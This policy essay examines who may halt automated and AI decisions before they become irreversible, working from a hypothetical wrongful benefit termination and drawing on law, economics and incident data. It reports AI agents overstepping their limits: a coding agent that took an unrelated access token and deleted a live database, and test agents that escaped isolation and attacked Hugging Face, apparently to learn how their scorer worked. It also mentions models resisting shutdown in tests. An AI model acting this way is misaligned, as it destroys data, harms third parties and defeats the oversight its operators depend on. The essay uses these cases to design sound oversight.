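# Who can stop a consequential AI decision before it becomes irreversible

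## What a stop right is

A stop right is a recognised power to suspend a particular action, or the system taking it, before the action is complete. Such powers are older than computers. A train passenger can pull the alarm cord, and anyone on an escalator may press the red button in an emergency. Stop rights now matter for artificial intelligence because public agencies and companies let software make, and often carry out, decisions that used to require an official's signature.

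Suppose a woman lives on a monthly benefit. On the 18th, software at the benefits agency compares her payments with wage records from employers, calculates that the agency overpaid her for seven months, and schedules her payments to end on the first of the next month. The calculation is wrong because an employer filed the same wages twice, but nobody at the agency has looked at her file. Her rent is due on the third.

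This is an automated decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses the term for both AI and software that applies fixed rules, and gives eligibility for social benefits as an example. The company that developed and supplied the software is the provider, and the agency that uses it is the deployer. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, which the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes, an agency that commissioned the software and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The claimant is the affected person because she bears the consequences, though she has never used the system.

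If the software also writes her the letter, opens a debt account, changes the payment file and notifies the housing office, it is an agent. Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, defines an agentic system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement, and notes its direct access to tools such as file systems and outside services. This matters to the claimant because a caseworker can halt a queued decision in one place, whereas an agent may have sent instructions to three offices before anyone notices the mistake.

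EU law classes AI systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page. The legislators' reason, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, is that people who receive such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. High-risk systems will need a means of interruption, but an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, the claimant therefore needs another way to stop the decision.

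### The five elements

A complete stop right specifies who holds it, what it halts, on what grounds, for how long, and who may lift it. In the claimant's case, for example, any caseworker could postpone the end of payments for up to 28 days if the claimant disputes the wage record, and a reviewer outside the debt-recovery unit could lift the stop sooner.

The holder here is the caseworker, but it could be an ombudsman or the claimant herself. The definition of what the right halts needs more careful drafting. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. If the software wrote the termination into the payment file on the 18th, switching the software off on the 25th does not help the claimant. The right has to cover the ending of her payments, wherever that instruction is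 now stored. Perez also explains that this is usually possible in principle, because an AI model only emits a request, which a conventional program with the necessary passwords and permissions turns into an action. Someone who controls that program can block the action whatever the model produces.

The grounds required for a stop determine whether anyone can use the right in time. The claimant can dispute the record with one telephone call, but if she must prove it false, she probably cannot do so before the first of the month, because the proof is in her employer's payroll files.

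A stop can last too long as well as too short a time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes lorry drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant near motorway slip roads, where merging cars trigger unwanted braking. The drivers sometimes forget to switch it on again. The paper proposes a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time, after which it resumes and signals that it has done so. This is a hold, meaning a suspension that ends at a set time or after a review. If the claimant really had been overpaid, an open-ended suspension that everyone forgot would let her debt grow each month.

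The power to lift a suspension can make the rest of a stop right useless. If a debt-recovery unit could release every hold within the hour, without giving reasons, the caseworker's power to place holds would have little effect.

European data protection law already gives the affected person a right with all five parts. Under Article 18 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who contests the accuracy of her personal data can have its use restricted. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* explains that the restriction lasts until the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, has determined whether the data is accurate. The controller then lifts the restriction, but must inform her beforehand under *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing*.

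This helps the claimant less than it seems to. The agency whose record she disputes also ends the restriction. The text permits continued use for reasons of important public interest, and an agency might argue that recovering public money is one. The right halts the use of the wage record, not the termination of her payments, so a termination already in the payment file might still go through. The GDPR may also change. Proposed amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

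### Approval, veto, override, appeal, shutdown and pause

Several other powers can also save the claimant's payments, or appear to. They differ most clearly in what happens when everyone is too busy to act.

| Power | How it works in the claimant's case | If nobody acts before the first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop right | A caseworker suspends the termination while someone checks the wage record | Payments end |
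| Prior approval | The termination has no effect until an official agrees to it | Payments continue |
| Veto | An official refuses the termination for good, unless another body overturns the refusal | Payments end |
| Override | An official substitutes another decision, such as a smaller debt repaid in instalments | Payments end |
| Appeal | A tribunal examines the decision, usually after it has taken effect | Payments end |
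| Shutdown | The agency switches off the whole system | Payments end, if the instruction has already gone out |
| Pause in developing new models | AI companies stop training new models; the agency's installed software keeps running | Payments end |

Prior approval protects a claimant even if nobody has read the file yet, but it delays every termination, including the correct ones. The AI Act requires it in few cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this double check for police, border and asylum work, and the rule does not cover benefits. A stop right lets the agency's routine work proceed, but it depends on somebody noticing a case that should be stopped.

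A veto and an override both settle the matter, while a hold only postpones it. The same article of the AI Act treats override and interruption separately. One point requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and another that they be able to interrupt the system itself. The separation makes sense because an official who overrides the termination has to work out what the claimant actually owes, while a caseworker who holds it needs only a reason for doubt. Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require and puts suspension lowest, since the user mainly has to decide when the system should resume. He derived the ranking from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users, but it is plausible for a busy caseworker.

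Appeals usually come too late for the claimant. A tribunal that rules in her favour can order the agency to pay the arrears, but it may not be able to give her back the flat if she has already passed the irreversible step, the point after which nobody can undo the main effect in time to prevent lasting loss. Some appeals suspend the decision under appeal, and these give the claimant a stop right.

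Shutdown gets most of the attention in AI policy. Perez mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, and a Korean statute that provides for "emergency shutdown". But shutdown is a crude way to stop a decision about one person. If the agency's software also issues the monthly payments, switching it off stops everybody's money, including the claimant's. The AI Act calls for a system to halt "in a safe state", which for the claimant means that payments continue, but Perez objects that the law does not settle what counts as safe.

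A stop can also affect more people than whoever ordered it intended. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A stop right is different from a pause in developing new models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. Perez notes that proposals about the pace of development leave open how anyone stops a system already in operation, which is the problem the claimant faces.

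### Three hard examples

In this definition, "recognised" requires authority, the legal or organisational entitlement to order a stop, and "power to suspend" requires capacity, the practical means to make the stop take effect. Borderline arrangements tend to lack one of the two.

A reviewer who may object to the termination, but whose objection doesn't delay it, has no stop right. She can write "wages look duplicated" in the file, and the payments still end on the first. The EDPS describes a real arrangement of this sort. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The reviewer would have a stop right if a small rule change made her objection suspend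 the termination until someone answered it. California's refinery standard, in Perez's account, explicitly separates the power to object from the power to stop. Any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

The second example is an operator with a working button whose manager forbids him to press it. He has capacity, because pressing it would keep the claimant's payments going. But he has no authority, and the agency can discipline him and reverse the stop at once, so he has no stop right. A milder version is harder to classify. The EDPS points out that operators may follow a system's recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding it if the system later proves correct. An operator who has written permission to press the button, but good reason to think he will lose his job for it, holds a stop right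 that he is unlikely to use.

The third is an automatic check that pauses any termination based on two identical wage entries, with no person involved. It would have protected the claimant on the 18th. Industrial plants use similar devices, in which sensors and valves bring a process to a safe state when pressure or temperature crosses a threshold. The check stops the action, but it cannot be a holder of the stop right because it is not a person or a body and nobody can ask it for reasons. The right belongs to whoever has the authority to set the check's threshold and to whoever may use the check to stop an action. If the agency has assigned nobody to review the paused terminations, the claimant keeps her money for now, but there is no proper way to end the pause.

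### Perez's four questions

Perez, who is interested in how law should organise stopping, asks four questions about any stop. The first, which he calls technical affordances, is what anyone can interrupt, at what point, how quickly and with what collateral harm. The second, interruption authority, is who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough to justify a stop. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

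The right to stop an escalator is simple. Anyone present may press the stop button in an emergency, the danger is visible, and ordinary knowledge is enough. Stopping trains involves several people, since a passenger can raise the alarm but drivers and controllers have to validate it and coordinate the other trains.

The fourth question matters most in the claimant's case. She knows she had one job and earned those wages once. But if the agency's rules treat the employer's record as true until an official confirms otherwise, her knowledge does not count before the first of the month, however many people the rules allow to trigger a stop. A drafter using the five elements can miss this problem by giving "reasonable doubt about the record" as the ground without saying whose doubt is meant. Perez's scheme has no separate question for how long a stop lasts or who ends it, although he criticises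 existing AI rules for neglecting the conditions on which operation may resume. Someone designing a stop right therefore needs both lists.

Perez also separates stopping from human oversight, although most legal writing has treated stopping as part of it. The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Perez argues that stopping is narrower because it is a fail-safe for when ordinary safeguards have failed, and does not include continuous supervision. It is also broader because a stop can happen without a human. A machine may halt itself and then summon a person, and certified flight-control systems can override the pilot. The check on duplicate wage entries is a stop of this kind.

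His further claim that oversight does not cover stops without humans is too strong. The EDPS paper is about oversight, and it recommends guardrails that halt a system in conditions it cannot handle. Its example is a welfare system that should alert an operator, and hand over control if necessary, when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. The narrower half of his distinction is more defensible. It means that a claimant who could never supervise the agency's software could still hold a right to stop one of its actions.

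## When an action can no longer be undone

The claimant's benefit ends on the first of the month and her rent is due on the third. The value of a caseworker's hold depends on what would happen to her without it. If the agency could put everything right a month later, the hold would save her little more than some worry.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

Some actions are physically impossible to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Others can be undone, but only too slowly or at too high a cost. A firm might be able to retype a year of lost orders from paper invoices, but it would go bankrupt before it finished. An action is legally final when no court or official has the power to reopen it, for example because the time for appeal has run out. Reversing a decision may also fail to undo the harm to the person, as when an agency pays a claimant everything it owes her after she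 has lost her flat.

| Action | Physically impossible to undo? | Too costly or slow? | Legally final? | Reversible only on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled payment | No, someone can send the same sum back | Often, once the recipient has moved the money on | Often between the banks, though the payer may have a claim to a refund | Yes, if the payer needed the money for a house purchase last week |
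| Deleted database | Only if no copy survives | Often, if staff have to rebuild it from other records | Rarely | Yes, for customers who needed the records that day |
| Hospital discharge | No, but an injury at home may be | Sometimes, if another patient now has the bed | Sometimes, once the time to challenge it has passed | Yes, if the patient gets worse before readmission |
| Published accusation | Yes, readers cannot unlearn it | Often, because other sites copy it | Rarely, since a court may order a correction or damages | Yes, if the correction appears after the person has lost a job |

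Refunding a payment may not undo all the harm it caused. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send them money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the payments regulator, found that the refunded share of losses rose from 54% to 65%. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that victims lost £316 million in the first half of 2026 and got back £205.7 million. But the banks pay these refunds, and the criminal may keep the original money. Frontier Economics also lists distress, shame and reduced trust among the harms, and a refund does not reliably remove those.

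Legal finality differs from the other senses because legislators can change a deadline, whereas they cannot bring back a database that has no copy. If the claimant misses her appeal deadline, the termination becomes final in law, even though a clerk could reverse it in the payment file in a minute. Missing a legal deadline is therefore an irreversible step only if it closes off the last practical way of preventing her loss.

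Irreversibility also comes in degrees. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much the same, but with different ecological features. The decision to put an action on hold should depend on the part of the loss that nobody can repair.

### Why waiting has value

Two 1974 papers on land use worked out the economic case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered irreversible development with uncertain consequences. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A conventional analysis replaces each uncertain value with its average and picks the option with the highest total. Henry proved that this method leads people to make irreversible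 decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The OECD chapter shows why with the example of a forest owner who can clear her land for farming in either of two periods. She knows what the land would earn as farmland, but she won't learn until the second period whether the forest is very valuable, perhaps for its genetic information. If she waits and the forest proves valuable, she keeps it and ends up with 320, compared with 140 if she cleared it then. If it proves ordinary, she clears it and gets 140, compared with 60 if she kept it.

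Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. A binding decision today to preserve the forest for ever is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190. The extra 40 comes entirely from being able to change course after learning something. In the OECD's example waiting also beats clearing the forest at once, which would forfeit any chance of the 320. Economists call the gain from waiting the quasi-option value:

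quasi-option value = expected value of waiting − expected value of the better immediate commitment

This argument holds only if the decision maker learns something while waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. But if a benefits claim sits unread in a queue for 28 days, the agency knows no more at the end than it did at the start. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. A hospital, for example, may not find out whether a patient can manage at home until she goes home.

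Waiting can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponing controls may avoid wasted investment but allows warming to continue. (A later section covers the harm that abrupt halts can do.) The mathematical case for caution is also less general than the forest example suggests. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails under some assumptions about people's willingness to trade off present and future benefits.

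There is little evidence on how large the gain is. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. Something similar is probably true of benefits. A refined theory of waiting will do little to help an agency that never considers how a wrongful termination harms a claimant.

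### When a hold pays

A simple rule captures most of this. A hold pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that a review catches the error in time, L is the loss that nobody can repair, and c is the cost of the delay. Without a hold, the expected loss is p × L. With a hold, the errors that the review misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L, and the delay adds c. The difference between the two is p × d × L − c, so the hold is worthwhile when this is positive.

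Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of terminations are wrong and that a review catches half of these errors in time. A wrongful termination costs the claimant 5,000 that arrears will not repair, and a hold costs the agency 60 in staff time and payments it may not recover. A hold then prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 100, which is more than 60, so the agency should hold. If the claimant has savings and would lose only 2,000, a hold prevents an expected loss of 40, so the termination should proceed. The break-even loss is 3,000.

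New information can change the answer for one person, because the 4% is an average over all terminations. If the claimant telephones to say that her employer filed the same wages twice, the chance of error in her case might be 20%. Even with a loss of 2,000, review would then prevent an expected loss of 200, against a cost of 60. A better review can also change the answer. If the reviewer can see the employer's payroll and catches 90% of errors, review prevents an expected loss of 72 at the original 4% and a loss of 2,000, which is just above the cost.

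The rule has some serious gaps. The agency pays for the delay while the claimant bears the loss, so an agency that counted only its own money would hardly ever hold. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewers cancelling a correct termination, which belongs in c. Both c and d depend on the length of the hold, because the fourth week costs about as much as the first but probably uncovers fewer errors. Losses such as homelessness or a ruined reputation are hard to put a figure on, so it may be easier to ask whether they are clearly larger than 3,000.

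### The British delay on suspicious payments

British banks can already place roughly this kind of hold on payments. A bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Under an amendment in force since 30 October 2024, it may take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions. The bank may delay the payment only if it needs the time to question the payer or a third party. By the end of the first business day after the order, it must establish its grounds for suspicion and tell the payer about the delay, the reason, and what information would help, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.

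Banks need grounds for suspicion to delay a payment, which keeps them from delaying whole classes of payments. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion. An unusual payment justifies an initial inquiry but is not by itself suspicious. Some firms responding to the regulator's consultation worried about delays to legitimate payments, and HM Treasury expected banks to delay only a very small percentage of payments.

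Under the British rules, the bank bears part of each side of the inequality. If it lets a fraudulent payment through, it may have to share the cost of a refund. If it delays a payment, it owes the customer any resulting interest and charges, such as a late fee on a credit card. It does not owe the profit on a missed investment, so its c is lower than the customer's. Its L is also lower, because the refund rule does not cover every loss. The bank therefore has less reason than the customer to avoid either fraud or delay, but its incentives are much better than those of a benefits agency that bears none of the claimant's loss.

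It is unclear how much fraud the delays have prevented. Before the power existed, the Treasury's best estimate of the net benefit was £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams over the main instant-payment system was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But it was evaluating the refund rule and the publication of fraud data, which overlapped with the delay power, so its figure cannot show that the delays worked.

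Some frauds last longer than a four-day delay. Victims of romance scams make around ten payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance figures in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026). The customer won't report the fraud in time, so the bank has to warn her and persuade her that she is being deceived. The Treasury wants banks to use the delay to "break the spell". Respondents to the FCA consultation warned that if a bank simply refuses the payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another firm.

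### The time condition

A hold worth placing is still useless if it comes too late. A stop can work only when

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time left before the irreversible step

The deadline for stopping a termination is often earlier than the date in the letter. Suppose the letter about the termination on the 18th reaches the claimant on the 22nd. She telephones on the 24th, a caseworker agrees to a hold on the 27th, and the payments office changes its file on the 28th, ten days after the termination. Her payment goes out on the first. But if the payments office closes the file on the 27th, the hold arrives a day late, and she goes without the money unless the agency can make an emergency payment before her rent is due.

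A fast AI agent may complete an action before anyone can notice and stop it. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day, describes what happened. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It ran into a problem with its login credentials, searched for others, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the database in nine seconds, with one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

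Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but perhaps sixty times too slow to stop the deletion. Railway employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. With the website's delay, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel the deletion.

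Railway staff already knew about this gap. Another customer had lost data the same way eleven days earlier, and an employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

PocketOS's data loss seemed permanent for a while. Railway stored the customer's backups in the same volume as the data, and Crane's most recent usable copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. It later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery came too late for the rental firms, which had spent a Saturday with customers at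 the counter and no record of their bookings while Crane helped to rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees, writing that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent, asked afterwards why it had deleted the data, listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a past action whether or not the explanation is true.

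### How engineers move or soften the irreversible step

People cannot notice, decide and halt in nine seconds, so engineers have to lengthen the time left or make the damage easier to repair.

The simplest method is to delay execution. A week after the deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also remain reversible for 48 hours. But a delay can confuse people. In another forum thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon complained that deletions were failing. They had worked, but the data stayed visible during the 48 hours, so the customer kept repeating the command. An agent that mistook the delay for a failure might look for a more forceful command. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the data, which helps if somebody reads the email within two days.

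Engineers can also separate preparing an action from committing it. Railway lets customers collect changes to a project, inspect them together and discard any they don't want. Nothing takes effect until someone deploys the changes. Like prior approval, this protects people even when everyone is busy, but someone has to attend to every change. It also fails if the agent can commit its own changes or bypass the preparation stage, as the Cursor agent did by using the API directly.

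A further weakness is the gap between approval and execution. An official might approve a payment at noon and withdraw her approval at 12:05, while the program that sends the money still relies on the noon decision. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) proposes keeping every action in a "Non-Effective State" until a separate component, at the point where the action takes effect, checks that the action matches the approved one and that nobody has revoked the approval. The paper is an unfinished draft by a single author who has related patent applications. But the idea is sound for stop rights in particular, because a stop would work until the moment the action takes effect.

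Backups reduce the loss from an irreversible action but do not change the point at which it becomes irreversible. They help only if the command that destroys the original data cannot reach them and someone can restore them quickly enough to limit the harm.

After an action has taken effect, a system can sometimes run a compensating action, such as refunding a charge or correcting a mistaken email. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this idea for databases. A long transaction ties up records that other users need, so they proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

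Suppose the agency's agent ends the claimant's payments, opens a debt account and notifies the housing office, and a caseworker then stops the agent. To compensate for these actions, the agency would restart the payments, close the account and send the housing office a correction. Somebody has to write a compensating action for each tool in advance, and that action may itself fail. Other people can also see and act on each step before the sequence finishes. If the housing office has already given the claimant's place to somebody else, the correction will not get it back.

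### When only the sequence is irreversible

Sometimes steps that are reversible on their own are irreversible together. Deleting a live database is a nuisance if a good backup exists, and deleting an old backup is harmless if the live database is running, but losing both can destroy a company. In PocketOS's case, one command deleted the data and made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway now also delays deleting backups.

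The hold rule can miss such a sequence if someone applies it to each step separately. Suppose a romance scam consists of ten payments of 500, with the other figures unchanged. Each payment gives 0.04 × 0.5 × 500 = 10, which is less than the cost of 60, so the bank never holds one. Together, the ten payments give 0.04 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 100, which justifies a hold. The hold would have to come early, because holding the tenth payment can save only the last 500. The bank therefore has to estimate the loss from the whole sequence that a payment probably belongs to. A run of payments to a new recipient also raises the chance that something is wrong.

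Reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result, and this is harder to prevent when different organisations carry them out. For example, a benefits agency ends a claimant's payments, which it can restart. Her landlord sends a notice, which he can withdraw. A court hears his claim, and she may still be able to pay what she owes. Then the landlord lets the flat to someone else. Each of them can truthfully say their own step was reversible when they took it, and perhaps none of them could see the others' steps. A later section on allocating holders discusses who should watch the whole sequence.

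A designer can do two things about this without knowing every step. First, the designer can treat an action as irreversible if it removes a way of undoing earlier ones, however routine it looks, so that an agent cannot delete the last good backup without a hold. Second, the designer can schedule the step that nobody can compensate for last. If the agency's agent can easily restart or correct payments but cannot recall a notice to the housing office, it should send the notice last, after the time for disputing the wage record has passed. A caseworker who stops the agent before then can still undo everything it has done.

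## Authority, means and knowledge: who can halt a system today

A caseworker who wants to stop the agency's agent before it writes to the housing office may be unable to. She has the authority to order a hold, but only the IT department has access to the program. The company that supplies the AI model could cut the agent off at once, but it doesn't know the claimant exists. The claimant knows that the wage record is wrong but has no way to stop the agent. The debt-recovery unit could check the record and stop the agent, but its managers judge it by how much money it recovers.

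Situations like this are the basis of the main argument for giving several parties a stop right:

1. A timely halt needs authority, capacity, knowledge of the danger and a motive to act.
2. In deployed AI systems, these lie with different parties.
3. Gathering them all in one party is impracticable or dangerous.
4. So more than one party needs a stop right.

Perez similarly argues that whoever has the legal authority to halt an agent may lack the technical means, that the people who best see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and that the company that profits from the agent may not want to interrupt it.

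The claim that halting a system takes authority, means, knowledge and motive is close to a truism, but it needs some qualification. An automatic check has no motive, though someone with a motive had to install it. Knowledge can also be partial, since a person needs to see that harm is coming but doesn't need to know why. The claims about how these four things are divided among the people involved with an AI system, and whether one party could hold them all, are factual and need more evidence.

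### Six places to halt an agent

An agent's model and the program that carries out its requests usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent, and none is sufficient alone.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can go on after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's production of new output | The model's provider | The program may carry out instructions it has already received |
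| The program's connections to tools and services | The deployer | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The server that runs the program | The deployer or a cloud company | The program may start again on another server |
| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with some requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Systems on chips already sold, because export controls cover buying chips rather than using them |
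| The power supply | An electricity company or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere; the power cut may also corrupt the logs |

Suppose the benefits agency runs its agent on rented servers and uses a model that an AI company supplies over the internet. If the AI company blocks the agency's account on the 25th, the agent can't plan anything new, but the termination is already in the payment file. The agency's IT staff could instead withdraw the agent's password for the payment file and correct the entry themselves. That would save the claimant's payment, but it wouldn't retract any letter the agent had already sent to the housing office.

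Some effects survive a halt at any of the six places because each halt acts only on the agent or the equipment it needs. Sent messages, completed payments and altered records remain in other systems or databases after the agent stops. Someone has to find and reverse them separately, with compensating actions like those described earlier. Without the logs, there may be nobody who knows what the agent did.

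Perez doesn't claim that his list is complete. An obvious addition is the recipient of the agent's instructions. The housing office could decline to act on the letter, and a bank can hold a payment whatever the sender's software does. Someone who needs to stop one action, rather than the whole agent, may do best to contact the recipient.

How far control is divided depends on the system. An agency that runs fixed-rule software on its own computers controls nearly everything except the chips and the electricity, while one that rents its model and servers controls much less. Perez notes that even at a single place, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt. The argument for several holders of control is therefore stronger for agents built from several companies' services than for older, self-contained software.

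Some researchers propose processors that keep working only while the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. Like prior approval, this would make the system stop if nobody acted. But Perez points out that the scheme would still depend on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence, and a processor may be doing many customers' work at once. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which is a good reason to control the stop through passwords, programs and servers that the model can't alter.

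### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards reduced. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. They set up a message board and got onto the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, counted more than 70,000 messages and concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked.

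Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing its source. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI had the authority and the means to switch the agents off, but didn't know that they were attacking another company. Hugging Face knew that something was in its systems and could shut it out, but had no control over the agents. If OpenAI had been the only company able to stop the attack, it might have continued until OpenAI worked out what was happening. Hugging Face didn't need a special AI law to act, because it was defending its own systems.

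This is good evidence that a victim can be the right party to stop an action, but it doesn't apply to every victim. Hugging Face had a security team and software agents. Stopping the attack protected Hugging Face, but the attackers could in principle have moved on to someone else. A victim can also block an intrusion more easily than a refusal to pay, because the claimant can't make a payment arrive by securing her bank account.

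The channel that a group of agents uses to communicate is another place to halt them, as the intrusion showed. Perez found no law or policy that covers that channel.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the harm

Perez also tried to measure how often people stop harmful AI systems, and what is missing when they don't. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

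The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. If a stop had been feasible but absent, Perez also recorded whether the missing part was legal or technical. He resolved disagreements himself or by rules he had registered before applying them to the whole collection. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

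Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In 340 of the 972, someone could have used an available stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but none was available. In 506 of those, no one had the legal or institutional power to carry out or compel the stop, and in 126 the technology was missing. Perez's data contain no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

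Here, "stop" means only the interruption of a harm in progress. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop. Of the 241 incidents that did involve a stop, companies, public agencies, courts or service providers stopped 209, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32.

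The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems. Of the 64 incidents of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, 51 lacked the technology and 13 lacked the authority. Among such incidents involving agentic systems, 30 lacked the technology and 5 lacked the authority. But Perez's "agentic" category includes self-driving cars and robots, and those 30 incidents involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and 1 other system. Six cases are too few to conclude much about an agent like the one at the benefits agency.

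The results have other weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both models could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed the models' answers on five.

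Much of the disagreement was over whether a way to stop the system was unused or absent. If a company could switch off its own system but no outsider could make it do so, either label is defensible. Perez's main example of missing authority is similarly ambiguous. COMPAS is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and American courts continued to use its scores in bail and sentencing decisions despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge in 2016 and allowed the scores with cautions, so one could just as well say that a court had the power to stop their use in that state and chose not to.

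The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm without attracting attention is less likely to be reported. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate for AI systems in general.

The rule for deepfakes matters even more. Perez classed fabricated media spread through online platforms as a legal gap because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable screening technology would call it a technical gap. When Perez reversed 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. But the models also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Leaving out those 249 would give 257 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, still about two to one. Reclassifying them as technical would reduce the legal share to 41%.

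The study therefore gives moderate support to the claim that the authority to stop a system often exists without the capacity to do so, or the reverse, and weaker support to Perez's view that law is usually what is missing. The contrast between types of system is probably its most useful result for designing stop rights. Wrongful benefit decisions look more like the cases in which a working stop exists but no outsider can require its use. With vehicles and robots, giving someone authority may achieve little until engineers build a stop that works.

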